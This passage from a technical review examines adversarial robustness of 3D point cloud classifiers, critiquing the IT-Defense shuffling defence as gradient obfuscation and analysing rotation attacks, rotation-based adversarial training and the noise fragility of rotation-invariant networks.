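A related shortcut from work on images does fail against shuffling. The attack in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) runs the network on randomly transformed images but computes the gradient as if the transformation did nothing, and averages over ten draws. This removed the apparent benefit of random blurring and JPEG compression, because those transformations leave every pixel roughly where it was. After a shuffle, the rows of the gradient no longer match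 the rows of the original input, so the same shortcut produces the scrambled gradient that IT-Defense relies on.

### The number of possible orders

The main theoretical argument for IT-Defense is that a cloud of $n$ points can be ordered in $n!$ ways. Zhang and colleagues say that an attacker therefore has only a $1/n!$ chance of finding the right direction at each step, and that ten or thirty random draws cannot cover so many possibilities. They also compute a "gradient information loss" of $\log n!$, which is about 8,770 bits for 1,024 points.

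These bits measure uncertainty about which order the defender chose. The attacker does not need to know the order, because the restored gradient is the same for all $n!$ orders.

This is hard to see in the formal model behind the argument. Zhang and colleagues describe a game in which the defender chooses a transformation $T$, the attacker chooses a change $r$, and the network receives $T(x) + r$. The attacker therefore changes the cloud after the shuffle, without knowing which point is in which row, which would indeed be very difficult. But someone who submits an altered cloud to a classifier makes the change before the shuffle, so the network receives $T(x + r)$, and every shift stays with its point. In the example, the attacker submits (1, 2.5), the defence may turn it into (2.5, 1), and the maximum is 2.5 in both cases.

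Two of the paper's own results also suggest that the defence does not work because of the number of possible orders. GeoA3 had a success rate of 32%, which would be impossible if success required guessing one order out of 1,024! possible orders. Zhang and colleagues also protected an image network designed to be invariant to shifts by moving each picture by up to 16 pixels. Even if the picture can move both ways along both axes, there are only 33 × 33 = 1,089 possible shifts, few enough to try them all. Yet the success rate of iterative FGSM fell from 98.70% to 0.10%, much as it did for point clouds. A misaligned gradient explains the drop in both cases, whereas the size of $n!$ could explain it only for point clouds.

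### Obfuscated gradients

IT-Defense belongs to a family of defences, already well known in 2021, that rely on obfuscated gradients. These defences make the gradient useless to an attacker, but the adversarial examples still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference, all of which claimed to withstand white-box attacks without offering a mathematical guarantee, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients.

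The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three ways in which gradients can be obfuscated. They can be shattered, meaning missing or incorrect, they can be random because the defence is random, or they can explode or vanish over many repeated computations. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that IT-Defense can be viewed as obfuscating gradients. Although the defence shuffles points randomly, its gradient is better described as shattered, because the randomness disappears completely once the order is restored. This also explains why averaging, the usual remedy for random gradients, did not help in their test.

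According to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), a strong sign of obfuscated gradients is that black-box attacks succeed where white-box attacks fail, since white-box attackers know more and should never do worse. IT-Defense shows this sign, because most gradient attacks on it have near-zero success while attacks made on the undefended model transfer well. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the usual list of signs is not conclusive, since a defence can obfuscate gradients without showing any of them. For IT-Defense, the identity $f(Px) = f(x)$ is enough to show that the gradients are obfuscated.

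Zhang and colleagues argue that, unlike earlier random defences, their method does not reduce accuracy or lose information about the input. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), give a reason to see this as a weakness. They studied image classifiers that apply a random transformation to the input, and concluded that if the classifier is invariant to the transformation, "the defense should not work". They argue that such defences help only to the extent that they disturb the classifier, and that the benefit disappears as the classifier learns to ignore the disturbance.

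They prove this for a simple case. The input is a single number, normally distributed with variance 1 and mean +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the classifier predicts the class from the number's sign. The defence adds random noise with mean 1. If the noise also has variance 1 and the attacker can shift the input by 0.5, their formulas give the following values.

| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Share of correct answers that survive the attack | Accuracy under attack |
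|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Noise, classifier not adjusted | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Noise, classifier adjusted to it | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Noise, adjusted, majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the third column, where the noise helps a little until the classifier becomes fully invariant to it. In the last column, the noise causes more errors than it prevents. PointNet is already invariant to the order of points, so shuffling its input corresponds to the bottom row from the start, with full accuracy and no added protection.

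Gao and colleagues also re-ran attacks on five earlier random defences without averaging over transformations. With smaller steps or different numbers of iterations, ordinary attacks succeeded between 96.1% and 100% of the time, because an iterative attack already averages over the randomness. Such averaging would not help an attack that uses scrambled gradients, because those gradients average to the uniform push described above. So the failure of plain iterative attacks on IT-Defense is not evidence that its randomness is stronger.

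Random transformations can sometimes help. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) finds that one such defence gave substantial robustness on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, but not on the larger images of Imagenette. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) concludes more generally that randomness rarely helps a defence unless there is a principled reason to include it.

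No independent group appears to have published an evaluation of IT-Defense, so the case against it rests on the algebra and the concession about transfer. The paper appeared in a security journal in 2023, and later authors have repeated its claim. *Robust 3D Point Clouds Classification based on Declarative Defenders* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists random permutation among effective defences, apparently referring to IT-Defense. It would be easy to check the algebra by attacking PointNet with the shuffle removed and then classifying the resulting clouds with the shuffle in place.

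### Networks that are only approximately invariant

The algebra is exact only for networks that ignore the order completely. PointNet++ groups points around centres chosen by farthest point sampling, which starts from one point and repeatedly adds the point farthest from those already chosen. Some versions start with the point in the first row, so a shuffle can change the centres and therefore the scores. For these versions $f(Px)$ is only close to $f(x)$, and some adversarial examples might fail under some orders.

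An attacker can counter the shuffling by averaging gradients over random orders, as long as they first restore each gradient to the original order. Any remaining protection would come from the network's sensitivity to order, which can also change its answers on unaltered clouds. The published results show no sign of such protection. Iterative FGSM succeeded slightly more often on the shuffled PointNet++ (1.27%) than on the shuffled PointNet (0.49%), so the scrambled gradients alone are enough to explain the low success rate.

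## Rotations that cause misclassification

PointNet has no built-in invariance to rotation. *On Isometry Robustness of Deep 3D Point Cloud Models under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tests what an attacker can achieve just by rotating the object. An isometry is any transformation that preserves all distances, such as a rotation or reflection.

The four attacked networks, PointNet, PointNet++, DGCNN and RS-CNN, were all trained on ModelNet40 with 2,048 points per cloud. Training included random scaling, translation and jitter, but rotation about only one axis, as in PointNet's original training. The training data therefore included chairs facing in every direction but none lying on their sides.

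### Searching for a bad angle

Three successive turns about the x, y and z axes can produce any rotation, so an attacker has only three angles to choose. In their main tests, Zhao and colleagues let each angle lie anywhere between −180 and 180 degrees. They divided each range into four parts, which gives 4³ = 64 cells, and the attack learned which cells cause errors.

The attack chooses cells by Thompson sampling. For each cell, it counts successes and failures, which together give a probability distribution for the cell's success rate. Before each try, it draws one rate at random from every cell's distribution and picks the cell with the highest draw. It then chooses random angles inside that cell, submits the rotated cloud to the network and updates the counts. Cells with few tries have wide distributions, so they sometimes produce the highest draw and get explored. Cells that often cause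 errors are picked increasingly often. The attack is black-box and keeps these counts from one cloud to the next.

The table gives attack success rates on ModelNet40, counting only clouds that the network had classified correctly before the attack.

| Network | One try | Two tries | Ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 92.69% | 96.92% | 98.28% |
| PointNet++ | 83.74% | 91.31% | 95.66% |
| DGCNN | 79.57% | 89.81% | 97.33% |
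| RS-CNN | 85.68% | 94.19% | 96.81% |

The first column matters most because Zhao and colleagues treat a single try as equivalent to a random rotation. The networks therefore fail on most rotations, and the attacker hardly needs to search. *Recovering Black-Box Point Cloud Models from Pose Shifts via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Park and Park, 2026) later also reported low accuracy on randomly rotated ModelNet40 objects, with 12.5% for PointNet++ and 16.0% for PointNeXt-S, a more modern network.

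Rotation is less likely to cause misclassification for some objects than for others. If each try on DGCNN had the same chance of success on every object, two tries would fail on about 4% of the clouds, but they failed on 10%. DGCNN still classified 2.7% of the clouds correctly after ten tries.

These results reflect the networks' training more than the cleverness of the attacks. A network trained only on upright objects can't be expected to recognise tilted ones. Uni3D, a much larger network that turns 3D shapes into lists of numbers for comparison, has the same limit. *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* (2025) found that its output stays nearly constant specifically when objects turn about the vertical axis. Newer systems that answer questions about 3D scenes also struggle with rotation. In *Do 3D Large Language Models Really Understand 3D Spatial Relationships?* (2026), the score of the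 best of five models fell from 55.5% at one rotation of the scene to 0.5% at four.

Large rotations are perceptible, as when a chair is lying on its side, but they matter because the object usually keeps its class. Zhao and colleagues describe a traffic cone that a classifier mislabels after a rotation, and cones do fall over on real roads. The students tested by Fu and colleagues still did much better than guessing on upside-down objects, so people would probably also judge most of the misclassifications caused by large rotations to be wrong.

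### Allowing some deformation

The second attack is a white-box attack and gives up exact isometry. It multiplies every point by a 3 × 3 matrix $A$, which can stretch, squash and skew the object as well as turn it. Zhao and colleagues penalise the departure from an isometry with

$$\delta = \sigma(A^{\top}A - I),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every point in place, and $\sigma$ denotes the largest singular value, the most by which a matrix can lengthen any vector.

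Every such matrix $A$ scales the object along three perpendicular directions by factors $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, and may also rotate or reflect it. The penalty is the largest of the three values $|s_i^2 - 1|$. It is zero for any rotation or reflection, because all three factors are then 1. Lengthening an object by 10% in one direction gives a penalty of $1.1^2 - 1 = 0.21$. If the penalty is $\delta$ and $\delta$ is below 1, every length in the object changes by a factor between $\sqrt{1-\delta}$ and $\sqrt{1+\delta}$.

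The attack starts from the best rotation that the black-box search found and then improves $A$ by gradient descent on

$$\sigma(A^{\top}A - I) + \lambda\,\Big(\max_{j\ne t} Z_j(XA^{\top}) - Z_t(XA^{\top})\Big)^{+}.$$

The second term is the error term that Xiang and colleagues used. The target class $t$ is the one with the second-highest score. The descent stops as soon as the network misclassifies the point cloud, so the penalty is zero if the search has already found a rotation that causes this.

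The attack succeeded on 98.88% to 100% of the clouds when it could use any angle and up to 1,000 steps of descent. Rotation alone was usually enough, without deforming the clouds.

Zhao and colleagues also report that these altered clouds transfer well between networks, unlike the shifted clouds of Xiang and colleagues. Any rotation would achieve much of this transfer. Clouds made to fool PointNet fooled PointNet++ 86.61% of the time, DGCNN 80.62% and RS-CNN 85.40%. A single try of the black-box attack fooled the same networks 83.74%, 79.57% and 85.68% of the time. Clouds made on the other networks did somewhat better, beating a single try by up to 9.6 percentage points. The networks share a weakness because they all learned from upright objects.

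### The claim about 2.81 degrees

In the detailed results for PointNet, turning an object by less than three degrees does not reliably fool the network. The abstract could easily suggest otherwise, because it reports that the white-box attack keeps a success rate of over 95% "even within an imperceptible rotation range" of ±2.81 degrees.

| Largest angle about each axis | Success with pure rotation | Success with deformation allowed | Mean penalty | Mean penalty where it is not zero |
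|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 99.3% | 100% | 0.001 | 0.201 |
| 45° | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.197 |
| 22.5° | 98.2% | 99.9% | 0.003 | 0.214 |
| 11.25° | 69.5% | 99.8% | 0.037 | 0.139 |
| 5.63° | 18.0% | 98.2% | 0.178 | 0.246 |
| 2.81° | 5.5% | 95.5% | 0.287 | 0.356 |

Pure rotations of up to 2.81 degrees fooled PointNet on only 5.5% of the clouds, even with up to 100 tries per cloud. The other 90 percentage points come from the deformation. A penalty of 0.287 allows a stretch of up to 13% ($\sqrt{1.287}\approx 1.13$) or a shrinkage of up to 16% ($\sqrt{0.713}\approx 0.84$) in the worst direction.

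Even this mean understates how much the attack deforms clouds when it needs to, because it includes clouds that it did not need to deform. Over the clouds with a penalty above zero, the mean was 0.356, which allows stretching by 16% or shrinking by 20%. The largest penalty in this range was 2.605. Shrinking cannot produce a penalty above 1, so that object must have become about 90% longer in some direction.

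The deformation is also larger than the rotation. A stretch of 13% can move a point at the edge of the unit ball by 0.13, whereas a turn of 2.81 degrees about one axis moves it by at most 0.05. The limit of 2.81 degrees applies only to the starting rotation. The published algorithm does not keep the angles within that range during the descent, and the penalty can't either, because it is zero for every rotation. The final matrix may therefore turn the object further than the abstract suggests.

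Without the original for comparison, a viewer may not notice a stretch of this size, since chairs come in many proportions. A slanted stretch is easier to notice because it changes angles as well as lengths. Stretching a square tabletop by 13% along its diagonal turns a right angle into one of about 83 degrees, which might look wrong even to someone who has never seen the original. Zhao and colleagues did not test observers. They show a staircase that PointNet labels "person" after a deformation with a penalty of 0.20, and judge that its overall shape is well preserved. They also argue that people easily recognise stretched objects, but someone can recognise an object and still notice that it has been stretched.

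They suggest that slightly miscalibrated sensors on self-driving cars could cause such errors by accident. A small orientation error rotates the cloud without adding a carefully chosen stretch, so the figures for pure rotation are the relevant ones. Even those figures describe the worst of up to 100 tries.

The results in the middle of the table are stronger evidence against PointNet than the headline result. A tilt of at most 22.5 degrees about each axis was enough to fool it on 98.2% of the clouds, and a tilt of at most 11.25 degrees was enough on 69.5%. People would still recognize a chair tilted this much, even if they noticed the tilt.

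### Training on rotated clouds

Zhao and colleagues tested the obvious remedy, rotation augmentation, by rotating each training cloud about all three axes with probability $p$. They trained PointNet 15 times for each of several values of $p$. With $p$ between 0.1 and 0.3, accuracy stayed around 90%, but the black-box attack still succeeded about 80% of the time. Higher values gave more protection but lowered accuracy. When they rotated every cloud, mean accuracy fell to 69.47%, and the attack that allows deformation still often succeeded.

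In *ART-Point*, Wang, Yang and Tao (2022) also trained on random rotations but found a smaller loss. Accuracy on unrotated test objects was 76.7% for PointNet, 82.3% for PointNet++ and 87.6% for DGCNN. The loss from augmentation therefore depends on the network and the training recipe. Part of it may arise because the network can no longer use pose as a clue to the class. *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui, 2026) reports that wider augmentation lowered DGCNN's accuracy on ten ModelNet40 classes from 95.0% to 84.7%, but that the remaining gap to a rotation-invariant network was about the same at every angle.

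Augmentation with random rotations protects a classifier better against random rotations than against rotations chosen to cause errors. The PointNet that Wang and colleagues trained this way scored 74.4% on randomly rotated test objects, almost as much as on unrotated ones, but only 55.6% when they chose the rotations to cause errors. The network had become nearly invariant to typical rotations, but it still misclassified many objects in at least one orientation.

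### Training on the worst rotations

ART-Point tries to fix this by training on harmful rotations in place of random ones. In symbols, it looks for network parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(X,y)}\Big[\max_{R\in SO(3)} J(\theta, XR^{\top}, y)\Big],$$

where $SO(3)$ is the set of all rotations about the origin and $J$ is the loss. The inner maximum is an attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on its results.

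Wang and colleagues needed an attack that produces pure rotations, and they rejected the white-box attack of Zhao's group because it also deforms the object. They compute how the loss changes with each of the three angles. A small turn about the z axis moves a point at $(x_i, y_i, z_i)$ in the direction $(-y_i, x_i, 0)$, so

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi_z} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(x_i\frac{\partial J}{\partial y_i} - y_i\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i}\Big).$$

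At each step, the attack picks the axis with the largest effect and turns the object a little in the direction that raises the loss. It succeeded on 99.54% of clouds against PointNet, 98.96% against PointNet++ and 98.51% against DGCNN. Wang and colleagues say this attack outperforms the earlier ones, but the rates they quote for those match what Zhao's group obtained with two tries of the black-box attack and seven steps of the white-box attack. With 1,000 steps, the earlier white-box attack did slightly better on PointNet and DGCNN, although it was allowed to deform the object.

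PointNet trained directly on the attacked clouds overfitted to the rotations it had seen, and its accuracy on randomly rotated objects was only 55.8%. Wang and colleagues noticed that a rotation that makes a network misclassify one bench tends to make it misclassify other benches. So they stored the harmful angles in a separate pool for each class, and during training they rotated each cloud by an angle drawn from its class's pool. They filled the pools by attacking several networks in advance, so they did not have to repeat the attack after each round of training.

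The table compares this method with random augmentation on ModelNet40.

| Network | Training rotations | Unrotated test | Randomly rotated test | Adversarially rotated test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | Random | 76.7% | 74.4% | 55.6% |
| PointNet | ART-Point | 85.5% | 84.3% | 85.6% |
| PointNet++ | Random | 82.3% | 80.1% | 58.9% |
| PointNet++ | ART-Point | 88.6% | 87.5% | 90.1% |
| DGCNN | Random | 87.6% | 85.7% | 65.6% |
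| DGCNN | ART-Point | 91.3% | 90.5% | 91.5% |

The gains on random rotations are substantial, between 4.8 and 9.9 percentage points. The last column is suspicious because all three ART-Point networks did better on adversarial rotations than on random ones, and even slightly better than on unrotated objects. An attack that starts from a random rotation and then raises the loss should reduce accuracy at least as much as the random rotation alone.

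The paper's attack success rates are also inconsistent with that column. The attack reportedly succeeded on 12.78% of clouds against the ART-Point version of PointNet. If that percentage covers only clouds that the network first classified correctly, as is usual, accuracy under attack would be about 75%, well below the 85.6% in the table.

One possible explanation is that the test rotations came from attacks on other networks and resembled the ones in the pool. Since the pool is sorted by class, a network could learn to associate certain orientations with certain classes, and the rotation itself would then help it identify the object. A more direct test is feasible because a rotation has only three angles. At ten-degree intervals there are about 23,000 combinations, few enough to try on a sample of objects.

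### Rotations tied to a class

Networks can learn a link between orientation and class. *Unlearnable 3D Point Clouds* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this to make data sets useless for unauthorised training. The method applies the same rotation and scaling to every training cloud in a class, with different values for each class. A network trained on these clouds learns to recognise the transformation instead of the shape, so it fails on ordinary test objects.

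Class-specific rotations of the training clouds reduced PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 from about 86% to 27.2%, and adding scaling reduced it to 9.2%. RIConv, a rotation-invariant network, still reached 88.3% when the data owner had only rotated the clouds. Randomly rotating and scaling the training clouds again partly breaks the link between transformation and class, and raised the average accuracy of ten networks to 56.2%, compared with 84.9% for clean data. An authorised user who knows the transformations can undo them.

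ART-Point draws on a large pool of rotations for each class, whereas this scheme uses only one, so any such effect must be much weaker in ART-Point. It could still raise a test score by a point or two.

### Searching for a good angle

Two recent methods have the defender search over rotations. In *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (Lin and Levie, 2025), the network looks at the object from all sides and gives each class $j$ the highest score it receives at any rotation:

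$$F_j(X) = \max_{R\in SO(3)} \Psi_j(XR^{\top}).$$

Here $\Psi_j$ is the score from an ordinary network, which need not be invariant to anything. If an attacker rotates the cloud first, the set of views stays the same, so the maximum does too. The search also runs during training, so the network can learn each class in whatever pose works best. Lin and Levie report that the method is more accurate on point clouds than augmentation or equivariant networks. The invariance is exact only if the search finds the true maximum. The method might also help an attacker who shifts points, because a wrong class needs a high score from only one direction.

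Park and Park apply a similar idea to trained networks that they can query but not change. Their program tries different rotations of the input cloud and keeps the network's highest-confidence prediction. On randomly rotated ModelNet40 objects, this raised accuracy from 12.5% to 34.0% for PointNet++ and from 16.0% to 48.0% for PointNeXt-S.

If the program could use the true labels to choose the rotation, the two networks would reach 86.1% and 92.0% accuracy. Most objects therefore have an orientation that gives the right answer, but the networks are often more confident at one that gives a wrong answer. Park and Park also tried following the gradient to a better rotation, but PointNet++ then reached only 14.9%. Gradients work for an attacker because most rotations cause errors, but a defender has to find one of the few that don't.

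## What built-in rotation invariance costs under noise

Augmentation makes a classifier only approximately invariant to rotation. A designer can instead build a network whose output does not change when the object turns, at least in exact arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues say that such networks may be more complex, slower or less accurate. In the benchmark by Chowdhury and colleagues, the rotation-invariant networks also did much worse than most ordinary ones when the points were noisy.

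### Three ways to build in invariance

RIConv, RIConv++ and RISurConv describe the surroundings of each point relative to a local reference frame, a set of axes that the nearby points themselves define. The axes turn with the object, so the description stays the same. Suppose the columns of a matrix $F$ are the axes around the point $x_i$. A rotation $R$ changes the axes to $RF$ and the offset to a neighbour $x_j$ to $R(x_j-x_i)$. The neighbour's coordinates in the frame are then

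$$(RF)^{\top}R(x_j-x_i) = F^{\top}R^{\top}R(x_j-x_i) = F^{\top}(x_j-x_i),$$

the same as before the rotation.

Vector Neurons replace each neuron's single-number output with a three-dimensional vector that turns with the object, and they use no frame. Let the rows of $V$ be the vectors in one layer and let $W$ hold the weights that mix them. For any rotation $R$, $W(VR^{\top}) = (WV)R^{\top}$, so the mixing is equivariant. Inner products between the vectors do not change under rotation, so a network can use them to compute an invariant answer. VN-PointNet and VN-DGCNN are versions of PointNet and DGCNN built this way.

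Principal component analysis (PCA) aligns the whole cloud before an ordinary network processes it. It finds the direction in which the points spread out most, then the direction of greatest spread at right angles to it, and rotates the cloud so that these become the first two coordinate axes. Each axis could point either way, so PCA needs an added rule to set the direction. Chowdhury and colleagues orient each of the first two axes so that the average cube of the coordinates along it is positive, and these two axes determine the third.

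### How jitter tilts a frame

A two-dimensional example shows why a local frame can be fragile. A point sits at the origin, and its first axis runs towards its nearest neighbour, at (0.05, 0). Another neighbour sits at (0, 0.2). If jitter moves the nearest neighbour to (0.05, 0.02), the axis tilts by about 22 degrees. The other neighbour has not moved, but its coordinates in the frame change from (0, 0.2) to about (0.074, 0.186), a shift of 0.076, which is nearly four times the jitter that caused it. The coordinates of any remaining neighbours change too, and those farther from the origin change more.

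These distances are realistic. If 1,024 points lie at random on a sphere of radius 1, a point's nearest neighbour is about 0.055 away on average. A frame fitted to many neighbours tilts less, because their shifts partly cancel. Distances between points don't depend on a frame, and in the example the second neighbour is still 0.2 from the origin.

PCA averages over all the points, so random noise should hardly tilt its axes. Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate changes the covariance matrix $C$, from which PCA computes the axes, to about $C+\sigma^2 I$, which has the same principal axes. The axes are less stable when the points are spread almost equally along two of them, as in a round table, or when the object is symmetric. The sign of the average cubed coordinate along an axis sets that axis's direction. In a symmetric chair, this average is close to zero for the left-right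 axis, so a tiny change can reverse the axis. If it is one of the first two, the third axis reverses as well, and the chair ends up rotated by half a turn.

### The benchmark

Chowdhury and colleagues compared ten networks: the three with local frames, the two with vector neurons, and PointNet, PointNet++, DGCNN, PointMLP and Point Transformer. They used computer models from ModelNet40 and ShapeNet, scanned products from ABO, and real scans of indoor objects and buildings from ScanObjectNN and S3DIS. They took seven classes from S3DIS and ten from each of the other collections, leaving out bottles, vases and cones, which look almost the same after a turn about the vertical axis.

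They rotated each cloud about one axis by up to 120 degrees, added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation between 0.005 and 0.05, or removed the points that a randomly placed camera could not see. Their main measure is embedding drift. The embedding $z(x)$ is the list of numbers, scaled to length 1, from which the last layer computes the class scores. The drift is

$$D = \cos\big(z(x), z(T_{\text{mild}}x)\big) - \cos\big(z(x), z(T_{\text{harsh}}x)\big),$$

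where $T_{\text{mild}}$ and $T_{\text{harsh}}$ are a weak and a strong version of the same change. For noise these are standard deviations of 0.005 and 0.05, and for rotation they are angles of 80 and 120 degrees.

Turning ModelNet40 objects about the vertical axis gave a drift of −0.0003 for RIConv and −0.0005 for RIConv++, compared with 0.169 for DGCNN and 0.259 for PointNet. Near-zero drift alone is weak evidence of invariance, because a network whose embedding had already changed completely at 80 degrees would also produce it. A more convincing test used retrained versions of the networks and rotated the objects in ten-degree steps about four axes. VN-PointNet classified 87.3% of the objects correctly at all 144 combinations of axis and angle, and VN-DGCNN classified 84.3%.

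RIConv++'s accuracy ranged from 90.7% to 94.7% in the same sweep. With 300 test objects, this means the network classified at least 12 of them correctly at one rotation and wrongly at another, although Chowdhury and colleagues call its invariance exact. The cause may be rounding or the way the program selects points. An attacker who searched over rotations might still find a few errors.

Under noise, the networks rank very differently. The table gives the drift on ModelNet40 and the accuracy when a rule assigns each cloud to the class with the nearest average embedding.

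| Network | Built-in rotation invariance | Noise drift | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGCNN | none | 0.105 | 94% | 85% |
| PointNet | none | 0.143 | 90% | 76% |
| Point Transformer | none | 0.149 | 92% | 74% |
| PointMLP | none | 0.264 | 91% | 58% |
| PointNet++ | none | 0.454 | 89% | 48% |
| VN-DGCNN | vector neurons | 0.154 | 87% | 72% |
| VN-PointNet | vector neurons | 0.332 | 85% | 50% |
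| RIConv | local frames | 0.447 | 91% | 44% |
| RISurConv | local frames | 0.529 | 87% | 38% |
| RIConv++ | local frames | 0.537 | 93% | 29% |

The networks with local frames were also among the most fragile on ShapeNet, ABO and ScanObjectNN, though not consistently on S3DIS. People would probably still recognise most of the noisy objects, although nobody tested this. In an experiment by Fu and colleagues, people correctly named 91.8% of objects when cubes of side 0.05 could move each point by at most about 0.087. Noise of 0.05 typically moves a point by about that maximum.

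PointNet++ has no built-in rotation invariance, yet it drifted slightly more than RIConv, so something else in a network's design can make it just as fragile. Pairs of networks that share a basic design give better evidence. Under noise, PointNet lost 14 percentage points and VN-PointNet lost 35, while DGCNN lost 9 and VN-DGCNN lost 15. A tilting frame cannot explain the larger losses of the VN versions, because vector neurons have no frame, and Chowdhury and colleagues do not identify another mechanism.

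Their evidence on PCA is weaker than they suggest. They rotated the test and reference clouds to their PCA poses without retraining the networks. With noise of 0.05, this lowered the average accuracy of the five ordinary networks from 68.3% to 52.7%. They interpret the drop as fragility introduced by the PCA frame. But the rotation also lowered accuracy without noise, from 91.3% to 73.7%, so noise reduced accuracy by 23.0 points without PCA and 21.0 points with it. The experiment shows that PCA lowers the accuracy of networks trained on other poses, but not that it makes them more sensitive to random noise.

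### Training for invariance

The noise cost could be inherent in invariance, or it could come from how these networks were trained. To find out, Chowdhury and colleagues retrained all ten networks on ModelNet40 with an extra term in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE}(f(x),y) + \lambda\sum_{k\in\{r,n,o\}}\Big(1-\cos\big(z(x),z(T_kx)\big)\Big).$$

CE is the usual classification loss. $T_r$ rotates the cloud, $T_n$ adds noise and $T_o$ hides part of it. The extra term is zero when all three changes leave the embedding's direction unchanged. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5.

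At a noise level of 0.05, retraining raised the accuracy of RIConv++ with its own final layer from 30.3% to 83.0%, while DGCNN's fell from 84.7% to 81.3%. The retrained RIConv++ tolerated random noise about as well as DGCNN and kept its large advantage under rotation, where the retrained DGCNN reached only 69.7% at 120 degrees. Most of RIConv++'s loss of accuracy under noise therefore came from its training.

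That test used the same kind of noise as the training. The team also ran a broader test on ModelNet40-C, an independently designed set of 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths each. Before retraining, DGCNN had the best average accuracy at 80.6%, and RIConv++ had 77.5%. After retraining, RIConv++ and PointMLP tied for first at 82.3%. PointNet++ came first in two further training runs, so the ranking at the top is not stable, but RIConv++ was in the top two every time.

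RIConv gained even more than RIConv++, rising from 73.2% to 80.7%, but the other three networks with built-in invariance did not improve. VN-PointNet stayed at 60.1%, and VN-DGCNN fell from 64.6% to 60.6%. RISurConv trained badly, and its accuracy on uncorrupted clouds fell from 89.2% to 75.3%. Introducing the extra term gradually over the first ten passes through the training data prevented this drop.

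The gains were narrower than the averages suggest. The next table shows accuracy for some of the corruptions, averaged over the ten networks. The last column is from a control that used the altered clouds as ordinary training data, without the extra loss term.

| Corruption | Before retraining | Change with the extra loss | Change with altered clouds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar scanning | 36.4% | +13.4 | +17.0 |
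| Occlusion | 43.4% | +10.5 | +12.3 |
| Impulse noise | 69.6% | +5.8 | +4.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 88.3% | +1.3 | +1.3 |
| Shear | 79.4% | −1.1 | −5.6 |
| Rotation | 82.0% | −1.3 | −5.4 |
| Added background points | 29.9% | −1.4 | −1.9 |

The lidar and occlusion tests both remove part of the surface, as one of the training changes did. Accuracy on background points started even lower but did not improve, and nothing in the training resembled them. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that accuracy on a corruption improves only if the corruption resembles a training change and the network did badly on it before. Impulse noise is a partial exception, since six of the ten networks improved on it without having trained on it. The control shows that the gains came from training on the altered clouds, while the extra loss mainly limited how much accuracy fell elsewhere.

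*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) reports a stronger result for images, where ordinary networks trained with a similar extra term outperformed networks designed for invariance. On point clouds, the two approaches performed about equally well, and both lost accuracy in gaining rotation tolerance. When Chowdhury's group widened the rotation augmentation for DGCNN, its accuracy with noise of 0.05 fell from 87.3% to 72.0%, a larger drop than on clouds without noise.

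All these figures come from small sets of classes. Chowdhury and colleagues trained the ModelNet40 networks on 450 objects in ten classes, and say the networks are less accurate than carefully tuned versions. When they repeated part of the retraining on ten other ModelNet40 classes, accuracy was lower, but RIConv++ again gained more on ModelNet40-C than PointNet++ did (5.1 points against 2.3).

### Random noise and chosen shifts

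The benchmark contains no attacks, and tolerance of random noise is little evidence of resistance to them. Noise of 0.05 on 1,024 points has an L2 length of about 2.8, roughly nine times as long as the shifts Xiang and colleagues used to fool PointNet, yet PointNet still classified 76% of the noisy clouds correctly. The narrow gains from retraining also give little reason to expect that training on random noise would protect a network against adversarial shifts.

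Published adversarial tests of rotation-invariant point cloud networks are hard to find. Zhao and colleagues attacked only networks without built-in invariance. A local frame looks like a good target, because moving the points that define it changes the description of many others. An attacker could test this by attacking RIConv++ and DGCNN with the same perturbation budget and comparing the success rates. If the frame is a weakness, the attack should succeed more often on RIConv++. The test should also include the retrained version.

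The closest evidence is about images. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) showed in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* that image classifiers are vulnerable to rotations and translations. Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018) found in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations* that rotation-equivariant networks were significantly less vulnerable to geometric attacks than regular networks on three image datasets. Their design should produce this result, but the result doesn't show how well they withstand small changes to individual pixels.

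Several studies suggest that robustness to small perturbations conflicts with robustness to rotation. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves this for an artificial two-class task that also allows translations. One pixel of each picture strongly indicates the class, and every other pixel indicates it weakly. A tiny change to all the pixels can reverse the weak signals but hardly affects the strong one. A small rotation or translation can move the strong pixel to any of $N$ places, where it is hard to find among the others. A classifier therefore has to rely on the strong pixel to resist the tiny changes, but do without it to resist the movements. The average error over the two attacks is at least $1/2 - O(1/\sqrt{N})$, so for large $N$ no classifier does much better than guessing.

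On real images the conflict was milder. Training against several attacks together usually added 5% to 10% error compared with training against each one alone. The proof also doesn't carry over directly to point clouds. It assumes that a classifier can recognise the strong feature only by its position in the picture, but rotating a point cloud preserves all the distances between its points, and an invariant network could use those to find the feature again.

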